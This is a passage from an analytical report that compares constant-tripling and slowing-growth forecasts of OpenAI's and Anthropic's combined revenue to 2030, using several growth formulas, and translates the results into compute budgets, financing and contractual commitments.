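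Size also slows growth, because a company's capacity to win new revenue often grows more slowly than the revenue it already has. A sales team of 50 can double in a year more easily than a team of 5,000, and a company that has already signed the largest customers has to find many more small ones to add the same amount again. For the two labs, tripling from $131 billion means adding $262 billion in a year, nearly four times the roughly $70 billion that Nvidia added in the second of its two exceptional years.

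Popular software products often fall short of exponential growth for this reason. Smart Bear's *Exponential growth* shows that Slack, the workplace messaging service, grew quadratically at first and then linearly for years, even though its users recruited other users. Revenue that grows with the square of a company's age goes 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. The company adds more each year than the year before, but its growth factor falls from 4 to 2.25, then 1.78 and 1.56, so percentage growth can fall sharply without anything going wrong. Dropbox's revenue later grew roughly linearly, and then that growth slowed too.

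If size causes the slowdown, growth depends on a company's revenue and not on how long it has been growing, so a company that expands faster slows down sooner. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* quotes an analysis of software companies, based on data from the investment firm ICONIQ, in which growth falls by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. Tripling involves about 1.6 doublings, so a company that had just grown 200% would slow to between 67% and 105% growth by the end of the year. Under the venture investors' rule, growth would fall only to 160–170%.

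The harsher rule fits the labs' record badly. OpenAI's run rate was $5 billion at the start of 2025, after tripling in 2024. By September 2026 it had risen tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, to $50 billion. Under the rule, OpenAI's growth should have slowed to between 20% and 52% a year by then, but its run rate rose about 2.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026. The rule misses by even more on the labs' combined figures. After 4.3 doublings, growth should have fallen from 210% to between 10% and 36%, but the labs grew 4.4-fold in ten months. The analysis found no software companies above $4 billion to compare with OpenAI, so applying the rule to OpenAI already meant extrapolating beyond the data.

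Gibrat's law, which the French economist Robert Gibrat proposed in 1931, holds that a firm's proportional growth doesn't depend on its size. A large firm is then as likely as a small one to grow by 10%, or to triple. Economists have generally found that the law fails for young and small firms, which grow faster than others if they survive, and comes closer to holding among larger ones. This gives limited support to projections of constant growth. Under the law, large firms grow no more slowly than small ones on average, but a firm's growth can vary randomly from year to year, so one that has just tripled is no more likely than another to triple again.

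### Whether the labs are exceptions

The historical comparison is weak because very few companies are comparable. If a forecaster picks seven and finds that none kept tripling past $100 billion, the true chance of doing so could still be anywhere from zero to about 35%, because even at 35% there would be a 5% chance of all seven failing. With 500 companies and no successes, the same calculation lowers the upper limit to about 0.6%. But most of those 500 would be retailers, oil companies and banks that never grew 200% in any year, so they are weak evidence about two labs that have.

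No formula determines which comparison group is right. A forecaster who treats Anthropic as a software company will expect growth of more than 100% to be very rare above $1 billion in revenue, as You and Bye say. They also cite Exponential View's observation that growth at traditional software companies usually spikes, then levels off one or two years after the product catches on. If the forecaster instead sees Anthropic as selling a new kind of labour, there are almost no precedents.

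A more substantial objection is that the labs replace their main product every few months with one that can do more, while most successful companies spend years selling one product to more people. Customers who had no use for last year's model may pay for this year's. If better models have driven most of the growth in revenue, growth may last as long as the models keep improving, and an adoption curve from an ordinary software company is the wrong guide. Nvidia is perhaps the only company in the comparison group whose product improved at anything like this speed, and it is also the one that doubled its revenue twice when it was already very large. Because it is only one case, it is weak evidence for the objection.

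Relying on base rates alone would also rule out every unprecedented event. Before ByteDance, no company on FutureSearch's list had gone from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue in less than 11 years. The AI Futures forecaster who argued for slowing as the default made a similar point. No start-up's revenue has ever grown to the size of the world economy, so a forecaster who relied only on start-ups' base rates would have to conclude that AGI will never arrive. He took this as a reason to think about AI capabilities directly, not to return to assuming a constant growth rate.

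Supporters of slowing growth can fairly reply that, although exceptions happen, most companies that look exceptional turn out not to be, so a forecaster needs strong evidence before betting on one. In the earlier hypothetical, a strong company has a 50% chance of tripling its revenue in a given year and an ordinary one has a 5% chance, so each year of tripling multiplies the odds that a company is strong by ten. If one company in ten is strong, two years of tripling make it very likely that a company is one of them. If only one in 1,000 is strong, three years of tripling raise that chance to just 50%, and the chance of a fourth year of tripling is about 28%.

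The labs have now produced a good deal of evidence that they are exceptional, and anyone who began with a strict outside view should give it weight. By late 2026, it is hard to argue that they are ordinary software companies having a lucky run. But this evidence covers only their growth from $2 billion to $131 billion. Size and a filling market may not slow growth at a constant pace, so a lab could do well by every measure at $50 billion and still run into trouble at $500 billion. One suggestion in the discussion after Kokotajlo's remark was to watch whether the labs could keep more than doubling their revenue each year at levels like $100 billion. The two labs together reached that level only in August 2026, so the first full year of growth from there will end in August 2027.

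## How far apart the two curves put revenue in 2030

OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of $105 billion in August 2026. If it triples every year, it will reach about $8.5 trillion in August 2030. If growth slows as You and Bye sketch, with the run rate multiplying by 3, 2, 1.5 and then 1.25 in successive years, it would reach about $1.2 trillion. These and the other 2030 figures below are this report's own calculations, not published forecasts.

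Revenue triples to $315 billion in the first year on both paths. Over the next three years, constant tripling gives $945 billion, $2.8 trillion and $8.5 trillion, while the slower path gives $630 billion, $945 billion and $1.2 trillion. The higher forecast is 1.5 times the lower one after two years, 3 times after three and 7.2 times after four. The gap looks smaller when measured in time, because a run rate that tripled every year would pass $1.2 trillion in the autumn of 2028, about 1.8 years before the slower path does.

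You and Bye offer their path as an illustration and don't say how long each rate would last. One year at each rate is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If each rate lasted two years, revenue would triple twice and double twice by August 2030, reaching $3.8 trillion. Constant tripling would then give only 2.25 times as much. To compare forecasts properly, we need formulas with an explicit speed of slowdown.

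### Formulas for slowing growth

Let *R*₀ be revenue at the start, *R* revenue after *t* years, and *g* the log growth rate at any moment. Log rates add up over time, so on a graph of *g* against time, the area under the line is ln(*R*/*R*₀). With constant tripling, *g* stays at its starting value, *g*₀ = ln 3 ≈ 1.099. The area after four years is 4.39, and revenue is

*R* = *R*₀ × e^(*g*₀*t*) = *R*₀ × 3^*t*,

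or 81 times the starting figure. Any slowdown makes the area smaller. The formulas below all start at *g*₀ and differ in what makes *g* fall.

Suppose first that growth slows simply because time passes, and that *g* halves at regular intervals. Then *g* = *g*₀e^(−λ*t*), where λ is ln 2 divided by the half-life of growth. Adding up the area gives

*R* = *R*₀ × exp[*g*₀(1 − e^(−λ*t*)) / λ].

With a half-life of two years, λ is 0.347. The log growth rate halves twice in four years, so 1 − e^(−λ*t*) is 0.75. The area is 1.099 × 0.75 / 0.347, or about 2.38, and revenue grows by a factor of e^2.38, or 10.8, to $1.1 trillion. A half-life of one year gives $0.46 trillion and a half-life of four years gives $2.5 trillion.

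This is the Gompertz curve, which the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz introduced in 1825 to describe human mortality. Epidemiologists now use it for short-term forecasts of outbreaks, including Zika and COVID-19, according to *Ensemble bootstrap methodology for forecasting dynamic growth processes using differential equations*. The curve has a ceiling because the area never exceeds *g*₀/λ. With starting revenue of $105 billion, the ceiling is $0.51 trillion for a half-life of one year, $2.5 trillion for two years and about $60 trillion for four.

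The Gompertz curve can also be written so that the growth rate depends on size instead of time. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, which applies growth curves to tumours, writes the growth rate as λ × ln(ceiling/size). Both versions describe exactly the same path, so if the labs' revenue followed a Gompertz curve, no one could tell from the revenue figures alone whether time or size was slowing growth.

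The Gompertz curve fits the labs' past revenue badly because its growth rate rises without limit as it is extended back in time. With a half-life of two years, revenue that is tripling annually in August 2026 would have been growing ninefold a year in August 2024, but the labs' combined revenue only tripled during 2024. A forecaster who uses this curve therefore has to assume the slowdown starts when the forecast begins.

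A second kind of formula makes growth depend on how large revenue has become:

*g* = *g*₀ × (*R*/*R*₀)^(−β).

Here β sets how strongly size slows growth. If the log growth rate halves with each tenfold rise in revenue, β is the base-10 logarithm of 2, or 0.301. With this rule (*R*/*R*₀)^β increases by the same amount, β*g*₀, every year, so

*R* = *R*₀ × (1 + β*g*₀*t*)^(1/β).

After four years the bracket equals 2.32. Raising it to the power 1/0.301 gives 16.4, so revenue is $1.7 trillion. On this curve revenue rises without limit, eventually in proportion to about the 3.3rd power of time, while percentage growth steadily falls. A company growing 200% a year would be growing 144% a year by the time its revenue had doubled. That is a 28% drop in the growth rate, slightly less than the drop of a third to a half in the analysis of software companies described earlier.

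Chowell and Viboud (2016), in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, use the same equation for epidemics, with a parameter *p* equal to 1 − β. Growth is exponential when *p* = 1 and slower when *p* is lower. They simulated 500 outbreaks with *p* = 0.96, fitted an exponential curve to the first three generations of infection, and used it to forecast the next three. The forecasts soon went wrong, even though the simulated growth was only slightly slower than exponential.

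For the labs, *p* = 0.96 would lower the 2030 figure from $8.5 trillion to $6.0 trillion, and *p* = 0.9 would lower it to $4.0 trillion. Halving the log rate with each tenfold rise in revenue corresponds to *p* = 0.7. Estimates for real outbreaks range from about 0.4 for foot-and-mouth disease on farms in Uruguay to above 0.85 for the 1918 influenza in San Francisco. Growth that looks roughly exponential early on can therefore have very different values of *p*, but estimates from epidemics are no basis for choosing *p* for AI revenue.

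The logistic curve described earlier has an explicit ceiling *K*:

*g* = *r*(1 − *R*/*K*), which gives *R* = *K* / [1 + (*K*/*R*₀ − 1)e^(−*rt*)].

With a ceiling of $5 trillion, about 4% of world GDP, *r* has to be 1.12 rather than 1.10 for revenue to start out exactly tripling, because the labs have already filled 2% of the market. The unfilled part of the market is initially 46.6 times as large as the filled part. That ratio shrinks at the constant rate *r* to 0.52 after four years, so revenue is then $5 trillion divided by 1.52, or $3.3 trillion. Revenue would be $1.7 trillion with a $2 trillion ceiling and $4.7 trillion with a $10 trillion ceiling.

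Two forecasters who agree on how large the AI market could become can still be far apart on 2030 revenue. If the ceiling is $5 trillion and revenue starts out tripling every year, a logistic curve gives $3.3 trillion, but a Gompertz curve gives $1.4 trillion because it starts slowing much sooner. The tumour study also uses a modified Gompertz curve in which growth stays exponential until the total reaches about 37% of the ceiling. On that curve, the labs' revenue would keep tripling every year until the spring of 2029, then slow sharply and reach $4.0 trillion in August 2030.

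### Results for August 2030

All the curves in the table start from $105 billion in August 2026. All except constant doubling start with revenue tripling. The fifth column gives the annual growth factor at the end of the four years.

| Curve | August 2027 | August 2030 | Share of 2026 world GDP | Growth factor in August 2030 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant tripling | $315B | $8.5T | 6.6% | 3.0 | None |
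| Logistic | $309B | $3.3T | 2.6% | 1.5 | $5T |
| Gompertz, half-life 4 years | $288B | $2.5T | 2.0% | 1.7 | $60T |
| Slowing with size, log rate halves per tenfold rise | $271B | $1.7T | 1.3% | 1.6 | None |
| Constant doubling | $210B | $1.7T | 1.3% | 2.0 | None |
| You and Bye's path, one year per rate | $315B | $1.2T | 0.9% | 1.25 | None |
| Gompertz, half-life 2 years | $266B | $1.1T | 0.9% | 1.3 | $2.5T |
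| Gompertz, half-life 1 year | $232B | $0.46T | 0.4% | 1.1 | $0.51T |

The shares use world GDP of $128 trillion for 2026, from Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which draws on the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) October forecasts. The $120 trillion used earlier is closer to the 2025 total. Voronoi's *The $150 Trillion Global Economy in 2030* (2026) projects that world GDP will exceed $150 trillion in 2030. Dividing by $150 trillion would lower every share by about 15% and put revenue under constant tripling at 5.7% of world GDP.

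Revenue would still be tripling at that share, so the labs would add $5.7 trillion to their combined run rate in the year to August 2030. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), from April, projects that the whole world economy will grow from $131.9 trillion in 2027 to $158.4 trillion in 2031, about $6.6 trillion a year. Revenue and GDP are not directly comparable, but a forecaster who projects constant tripling should either expect AI to speed up world growth well before the end of 2030 or explain which other spending AI would replace.

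At the other end of the table, a half-life of one year is hard to defend. Under it, the labs' combined revenue would never reach five times its August 2026 level. You and Bye argue that if combined revenue passes $300 billion in the next year, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if capabilities stop improving in August 2027, because customers will still be adopting what already exists. The one-year curve does not quite contradict them, because it reaches only $232 billion by August 2027, short of the $300 billion threshold. But it requires growth to slow almost at once, and to keep slowing even if the models get better.

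OpenAI's own projection of its 2030 revenue, $284 billion according to The Information, gives a rough outside check on the lower curves. OpenAI had about 38% of the two labs' combined run rate in August 2026. If it had the same share in 2030, their combined revenue would be about $750 billion, between the Gompertz results for half-lives of one and two years. This check deserves little weight because more than a third of OpenAI's projected revenue, $102 billion, was to come from advertising, which it began testing only in February 2026.

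The spread is wide in 2030 but narrow at first. In November 2026, three months into the forecast, the curves that start with tripling all give between $135 billion and $138 billion. By August 2027 they range from $232 billion to $315 billion, or from $266 billion to $315 billion without the one-year half-life. The gap in that second range is about 16% of the top figure, slightly less than the 17% added to the September total by putting OpenAI on Anthropic's accounting basis.

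The curves stay close early on because they start at the same level and growth rate, and differ at first only in how quickly that growth rate changes. The Gompertz curve's shortfall in log revenue relative to constant tripling initially grows with the square of time, and is about ½*g*₀λ*t*² when *t* is small. With a half-life of two years, the shortfall is about 1% after three months and 17% after a year. The logistic curve takes longer to separate. In August 2028 it would still be at $840 billion, against $945 billion for constant tripling.

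Fitting the formulas to past revenue wouldn't settle the matter. *GrowthPredict* (Chowell, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2024) presents software that fits most of these curves to a series of data and estimates uncertainty by simulating new data from the best-fitting curve, then refitting the curve to each simulation. Like the earlier interval for OpenAI's growth, the resulting range assumes that the chosen curve is correct, and the software is meant for short-term forecasts, not ones four years ahead. A more basic problem is that the labs' combined growth rose from 2024 to 2026, so a fit to those years would give negative values of λ and β, with growth speeding up over time and with size. The half-lives in the table are assumptions about a slowdown that doesn't appear in the annual record.

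### The starting growth rate

Constant doubling and size-based slowing that starts from tripling both give $1.7 trillion in 2030, so the assumed growth rate matters as much as the shape of the curve. Constant doubling is well behind after one year but is growing faster at the end. By August 2031 it would be at $3.4 trillion, compared with $2.7 trillion for the size-based curve.

With constant growth, revenue is multiplied by the starting growth factor four times by 2030. A factor of 3 gives $8.5 trillion, while 2.5 gives $4.1 trillion and 4 gives $26.9 trillion. In an earlier comparison of the two labs, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's revenue had grown 3.4-fold a year since first reaching $1 billion. Applying that factor to the combined total gives $14 trillion in 2030.

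If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, as it has in the past, it would soon exceed the size of the world economy. Even at the slower, sevenfold annual pace that Epoch AI measured from July 2025, revenue would grow from $65 billion in the summer of 2026 to $156 trillion four years later.

Slowing growth reduces the effect of the starting rate on 2030 revenue but doesn't eliminate it. With a two-year half-life, four years of growth equal 2.16 years at the initial rate, so revenue is multiplied by the starting annual growth factor raised to the power of 2.16 instead of 4. Revenue reaches $0.47 trillion if it initially doubles each year and $1.1 trillion if it initially triples.

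The labs' recent pace differs from both of those. The latest figures show combined revenue growing at an annualised rate of 5.9-fold since the start of 2026. If growth had started at that rate in August and then slowed with a two-year half-life, revenue would reach $4.9 trillion in August 2030. Starting from the 7.5-fold rate that You and Bye calculated in August, it would reach $8.2 trillion, almost the same as with constant tripling.

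A forecaster can expect a rapid slowdown and still agree with the constant-tripling forecast for 2030. This weakens the usual description of tripling as the aggressive assumption and slowing as the cautious one. But the agreement between the two forecasts does not make $8.2 trillion a good central estimate, because the 7.5-fold figure is so unreliable.

### Starting a year earlier or later

Starting the tripling forecast a year earlier, in August 2025, cuts the 2030 figure by more than half. OpenAI's run rate was $13 billion that month, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's was about $4 billion, if we assume steady growth from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $9 billion at the end. Tripling the combined $17 billion every year for five years would give $4.1 trillion in August 2030. The later forecast is higher because the labs' revenue grew about sixfold in the intervening year instead of tripling.

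The slowing forecasts change much more. A Gompertz curve with a two-year half-life, starting from $17 billion in August 2025, gives $0.23 trillion for August 2030. Restarting it from $105 billion a year later gives $1.1 trillion, nearly five times as much. Revenue in August 2026 was 2.4 times what the earlier curve predicted, which accounts for about half of the increase on a log scale. The rest comes from resetting the growth rate to 3x a year, when the earlier curve had it falling to about 2.2x by August 2026.

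A forecaster who restarts the curve every year always predicts that the slowdown is about to begin. If growth stays high for another year, the forecast rises both because revenue is higher than expected and because the slowdown now starts a year later. Keeping the original start date would avoid this, but the forecast would then rely on a growth rate that the newest figures contradict.

A later slowdown has a similar effect, with each year of delay more than doubling the 2030 figure. If revenue triples once more, to $315 billion in August 2027, and only then starts to slow with a two-year half-life, it would reach $2.4 trillion in August 2030 instead of $1.1 trillion. On You and Bye's path, a second year of tripling before the slowdown raises the result from $1.2 trillion to $2.8 trillion.

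By comparison, updating the constant-growth forecast from August to late October 2026 barely changes it, because the labs' revenue grew at close to an annual tripling pace between those dates. Tripling each year from the newer combined figure of $131 billion gives $8.4 trillion for August 2030.

### Which 2030 figure to quote

The gap between the forecasts depends on whether the measure is run rate or booked revenue and, for a run rate, on the date chosen. The table below treats the August figures as mid-month values and assumes that revenue on You and Bye's path keeps growing at 25% a year after August 2030.

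| Meaning of "2030 revenue" | Constant tripling | You and Bye's path | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run rate on 1 January 2030 | $4.3T | $1.03T | 4.2 |
| Revenue booked during 2030 | $7.8T | $1.15T | 6.8 |
| Run rate in mid-August 2030 | $8.5T | $1.18T | 7.2 |
| Run rate on 31 December 2030 | $12.8T | $1.28T | 10.0 |

The definition of 2030 revenue makes little difference on the slower path, where the highest figure is only 25% above the lowest, but with constant tripling the highest is three times the lowest. Two people who both expect the labs to triple their revenue every year could therefore quote $4 trillion and $13 trillion for "2030" while making the same forecast. The year-end run rate is mostly a guide to revenue in 2031. Booked revenue for the year is the natural figure to compare with GDP or a company's own projections, because those also cover full years.

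### Averages and medians

A forecaster who is unsure which curve is right might give each one a probability and take the weighted average. The fastest curve has the most influence on the result. For example, if the seven curves in the results table that start with tripling get equal weight, their average for August 2030 is $2.7 trillion and their median is $1.7 trillion. Five of the seven are below the average, and constant tripling alone accounts for 45% of it.

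Adding an even faster curve makes the problem worse. If the forecaster gives a 5% chance to constant fourfold growth, which leads to $26.9 trillion, and lowers the other weights to compensate, the average rises from $2.7 trillion to $3.9 trillion while the median stays at $1.7 trillion.

This happens because compounding makes high growth rates add more to revenue than equally likely low ones subtract. A hypothetical forecaster's central guess might be that revenue will double each year on average, with about a two-in-three chance that the average growth factor will be between 1.5 and 2.7. If uncertainty about the log growth rate follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 0.3, median revenue after *t* years is *R*₀ × 2^*t*, and the mean is larger by a factor of exp(σ²*t*²/2). That factor is only 1.05 after one year, but 2.05 after four. The forecaster's median for August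 2030 is $1.7 trillion and the mean is about $3.5 trillion, though revenue has only a 27% chance of exceeding the mean.

The mean is still the right number for some readers, such as an investor whose payoff rises in proportion to lab revenue, because it accounts for the small chance of an enormous result. The median is more useful to someone who wants to know what will probably happen, so a forecast that includes constant tripling should report both. Both numbers depend on the probability assigned to each curve. If the chance of constant tripling were above one half, the median would jump to $8.5 trillion.

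## What each curve implies for compute budgets

A forecaster can turn revenue into computing capacity in three steps. Revenue times the compute share, which is the fraction of revenue a lab spends on computing, gives the part of the compute budget that revenue can carry. Money from investors and lenders adds to that. Dividing the total by the price of computing gives physical capacity, in chips or in gigawatts of data centre power:

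capacity = (revenue × compute share + outside capital) / price of computing.

Switching from constant tripling to slowing growth directly changes only the revenue term. But the other terms also depend on revenue, because investors put more money into a fast-growing company, and a lab that needs chips quickly pays more for each one.

### How much revenue goes on computing

Anthropic's prospectus is the best source for the share of revenue spent on compute. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), the filing shows that the company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That was 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter. Spending rose by nearly 80% between the two quarters, while revenue rose by 47%. In all of 2023, the company spent $433 million, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by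 4x per year*.

Part of that jump reflects higher prices. About half of the third-quarter bill, $5.0 billion, went on capacity that Anthropic had rented at short notice. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the filing's statement that this "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. If, hypothetically, it cost twice as much, all of the quarter's computing would have cost $7.4 billion under multi-year contracts, or 44% of revenue.

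Spending about 60% of revenue on computing is close to the most Anthropic can currently sustain. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, including $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so it could have spent roughly 67% of revenue on computing and broken even. At 80%, only a fifth of revenue would have been left for salaries, sales, the cloud providers' cut and other costs, which together took about a third.

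OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026). In a July presentation, it expected revenue of roughly $36 billion for the year, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Compute spending would therefore be about 140% of revenue.

OpenAI's first-quarter accounts, which The Information obtained and 龙 (2026) summarises in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, show a similar pattern. OpenAI had revenue of $5.7 billion and spent $3.5 billion on serving customers, mostly the cost of running its models. That left $2.2 billion towards research and development, which cost $8.6 billion. Some of the research money went on salaries, so the accounts don't give the exact share spent on compute, but OpenAI needed investors to pay for most of its research.

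Anthropic's annualised spending of $40 billion and OpenAI's $50 billion together equal around 87% of their revenue of $68 billion and $36 billion. This figure is rough because it mixes one company's latest quarter with the other's full year. The 60% share is a guess at the spending that revenue alone could fund in 2030, and is well below the share that the two labs spend today with investors' help.

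Holding the share constant also assumes that compute spending will grow more slowly than it has. Josh You estimates that it has been growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x a year at OpenAI. If Anthropic kept quadrupling its spending while its revenue tripled, compute's share of its revenue would rise by a third each year and pass 100% in under two years. Spending eventually has to grow at about the same rate as revenue.

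### Budgets in 2030

The table applies three compute shares to the August 2030 run rates that follow from You and Bye's starting figure of $105 billion. All the budgets are annual rates.

| Curve | Run rate, August 2030 | Budget at 40% | Budget at 60% | Budget at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant tripling | $8.5T | $3.4T | $5.1T | $6.8T |
| Logistic, $5T ceiling | $3.3T | $1.3T | $2.0T | $2.6T |
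| Slowing with size | $1.7T | $0.7T | $1.0T | $1.4T |
| Gompertz, half-life 2 years | $1.1T | $0.5T | $0.7T | $0.9T |

If labs spend 60% of revenue on computing, their budgets would be about $5.1 trillion a year under constant tripling and $0.7 trillion if growth has a half-life of two years. Uncertainty about the share spent on computing matters much less than the choice of curve. Even at an 80% share, the slowest curve in the table supports only about a quarter of the budget that constant tripling supports at 40%. Labs on the slowest curve would have to spend three times their revenue to match that budget.

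Industry-wide capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. The labs' budgets aren't directly comparable with that figure because labs rent most of their hardware. Their budgets are largely annual fees, while capital spending pays for chips and buildings that last for years. To compare the two, a forecaster needs to know what a gigawatt of capacity costs to build and to rent.

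Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of how Anthropic is paying for its expansion, provides figures for both chips and data centres. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of systems that use Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. They lent another $15.2 billion for data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, or about $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Chips and buildings together therefore cost roughly $45 billion per gigawatt. Spreading the chips over their five-year lease and the buildings over ten years, with interest close to the lenders' rates, gives about $10 billion per gigawatt each year, before electricity and suppliers' profits.

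OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill and capacity, given earlier, imply a slightly higher price of about $13 billion per gigawatt if its capacity grew smoothly over the year.

At $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt, the $5.1 trillion budget under constant tripling would rent 390 to 510 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity use of the United States. The $0.7 trillion budget under slowing growth would rent about 50 to 70 gigawatts. Building that capacity by August 2030, at $45 billion per gigawatt, would require $18 trillion to $23 trillion of chips and data centres under constant tripling, and $2.4 trillion to $3.1 trillion under slowing growth.

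If the industry's capital spending held steady at $1 trillion a year, it would total $4 trillion over four years. That would be enough for the slower curve, provided the labs could rent most of what the industry built. Constant tripling would require around five times as much. Epoch AI thinks that, with spending already so high, a large acceleration in compute production would require "dramatic economic changes".

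These estimates use today's prices, but chips keep improving. If, for example, each dollar bought 30% more computing every year, it would buy 2.9 times as much in August 2030 as in August 2026. This would multiply capacity on every curve equally, so constant tripling would still pay for 7.5 times as much computing as the slower curve. The gap would narrow only if faster growth drove up the price of chips, as Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals suggest it might.

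### What outside capital adds

Lenders have been willing to finance Anthropic's expansion ahead of its revenue growth. In November 2025, when its run rate was below $9 billion, the company announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind those plans, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue surged.

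Anthropic didn't borrow most of this money itself. For the TPU systems, a company set up for the purpose borrows from investors, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the debt. Broadcom, which supplies the systems and gains when more of them go into use, has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that protected debt pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion, which Broadcom's promise doesn't cover, pays 8.5%, partly because it is also repaid last.

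Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. The evidence supports this for sums in the tens of billions of dollars. Even at that scale, the lenders relied heavily on guarantees from Broadcom and Google, which have large businesses of their own but could not guarantee trillions.

Debt like this lets suppliers build sooner, but Anthropic still pays for the equipment through its lease, and those payments are already part of its compute spending. Adding the debt to the compute budget would count the same chips twice.

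Money that covers a lab's losses lets the lab spend more than it earns. OpenAI's July presentation forecast negative free cash flow totaling $278 billion from 2026 through 2030, an average of about $56 billion a year. That is a large sum for one company to raise, but it is only about 1.3% of the $4.4 trillion a year that separates the two budgets in August 2030.

Outside capital could widen the gap between the compute budgets on the two curves. Lenders and shareholders provide money based on expected revenue, so they are likely to put in less if growth slows. A lab on the slower curve could therefore lose some of its outside funding when it most needed it.

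### OpenAI's spending plans

OpenAI has raised its spending plans several times in 2026. In February it gave investors a target of around $600 billion for compute by 2030. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported an increase in July, and that month's presentation put the total at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Stan warns that the $856 billion covers "computing power and infrastructure", so some of the apparent increase since February may come from a broader definition.

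The July presentation also forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030, up from the $284 billion that OpenAI projected earlier in the year. If revenue grows at a steady rate from $36 billion in 2026, it will total about $760 billion from 2026 through 2030. OpenAI's planned spending on computing and infrastructure would then equal about 113% of its revenue, with partners paying for much of the construction.

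Under the plan, spending growth would still slow sharply. If compute spending starts at $50 billion in 2026, it has to grow at a steady rate of about 1.6x a year to total $856 billion by the end of 2030, reaching roughly $370 billion in that year. At OpenAI's recent growth of 3x a year, annual spending would reach about $4 trillion in 2030.

OpenAI may revise the plan again, and it has good reasons to show investors a growth rate it can beat. But its published targets are all far below the amount of computing that constant tripling would pay for.

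### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic's commitments are legally firmer than OpenAI's targets. It has promised to pay $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

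The next table compares these commitments with the compute spending that revenue would support. The projections start from Anthropic's run rate of $71 billion at the end of September, with 60% of revenue spent on compute.

| | October 2026 to September 2027 | October 2026 to December 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | $70.7B | $451.6B |
| Gompertz, half-life 2 years | $72B | $1.0T |
| Constant tripling | $78B | $4.1T |

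In the first year, the commitments take up almost the whole budget on either curve. By the end of 2030, they amount to about 45% of cumulative spending on the slower curve and 11% under constant tripling.

Anthropic's commitments are a minimum, so they don't show that the company expects something close to the slower curve. They include only what it has signed so far, and it is still signing more. The total rose from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion between the filings of 2 and 10 November. Contracts for distant years are always incomplete, because a lab that will need chips in 2030 can order many of them in 2028.

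Anthropic also has a reason to sign contracts for less compute than it expects to use. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in December 2025 that buying too little capacity could send customers to competitors, while buying too much could leave the company unable to pay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that he said the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which means there is about a 90% chance that growth will be higher. If Anthropic still follows this rule, its median forecast is well above the revenue it needs to meet its contracts.

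Even so, Anthropic would struggle to meet its near-term commitments if its revenue suddenly stopped growing. It has $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. To keep that to 60% of revenue or less, it has to earn about $118 billion that year, which would require its run rate to grow roughly 2.6-fold, to around $180 billion. If the run rate stayed at $71 billion, the commitments would take practically all of its revenue.

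Anthropic has few matching commitments from its customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. The company has been trying to move business customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments by offering lower prices. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, notes that Anthropic warned in the filing that it needs "significant" revenue growth to meet its obligations.

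Some of the computing contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic must pay a minimum amount even if it doesn't use the capacity. If revenue fell short, the company would have to raise money, cut other costs or find someone to take over the spare capacity. In mid-November it set terms for a share sale of up to $64.35 billion and a separate $26 billion placement, which together could cover one year of weak revenue but not several.

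Take-or-pay contracts therefore delay the effect of slower revenue growth on compute. At first, compute would take up a larger share of revenue, because the bill would stay fixed while revenue fell short of expectations. The lab might even have more capacity for research if customers used less. The cuts would come later, when the lab stopped signing new contracts.

If a lab defaults under the TPU agreement, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for the equipment to be sold, and another company could then use the chips. A slowdown at one lab therefore affects a forecast of that lab's computing more than a forecast of the world's, at least until suppliers cut production.

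### The effect on forecasts of AI progress

Several models of AI progress take the growth of computing power as an input. One of them, the AI Futures Model described earlier, has 33 parameters and allows for slower growth as labs run into limits on investment, chips and energy. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reduces it to eight parameters in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, making the role of computing easier to follow.

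METR's model has two main equations:

*R* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ

*S*′ = *R* × *S*^(1−β)

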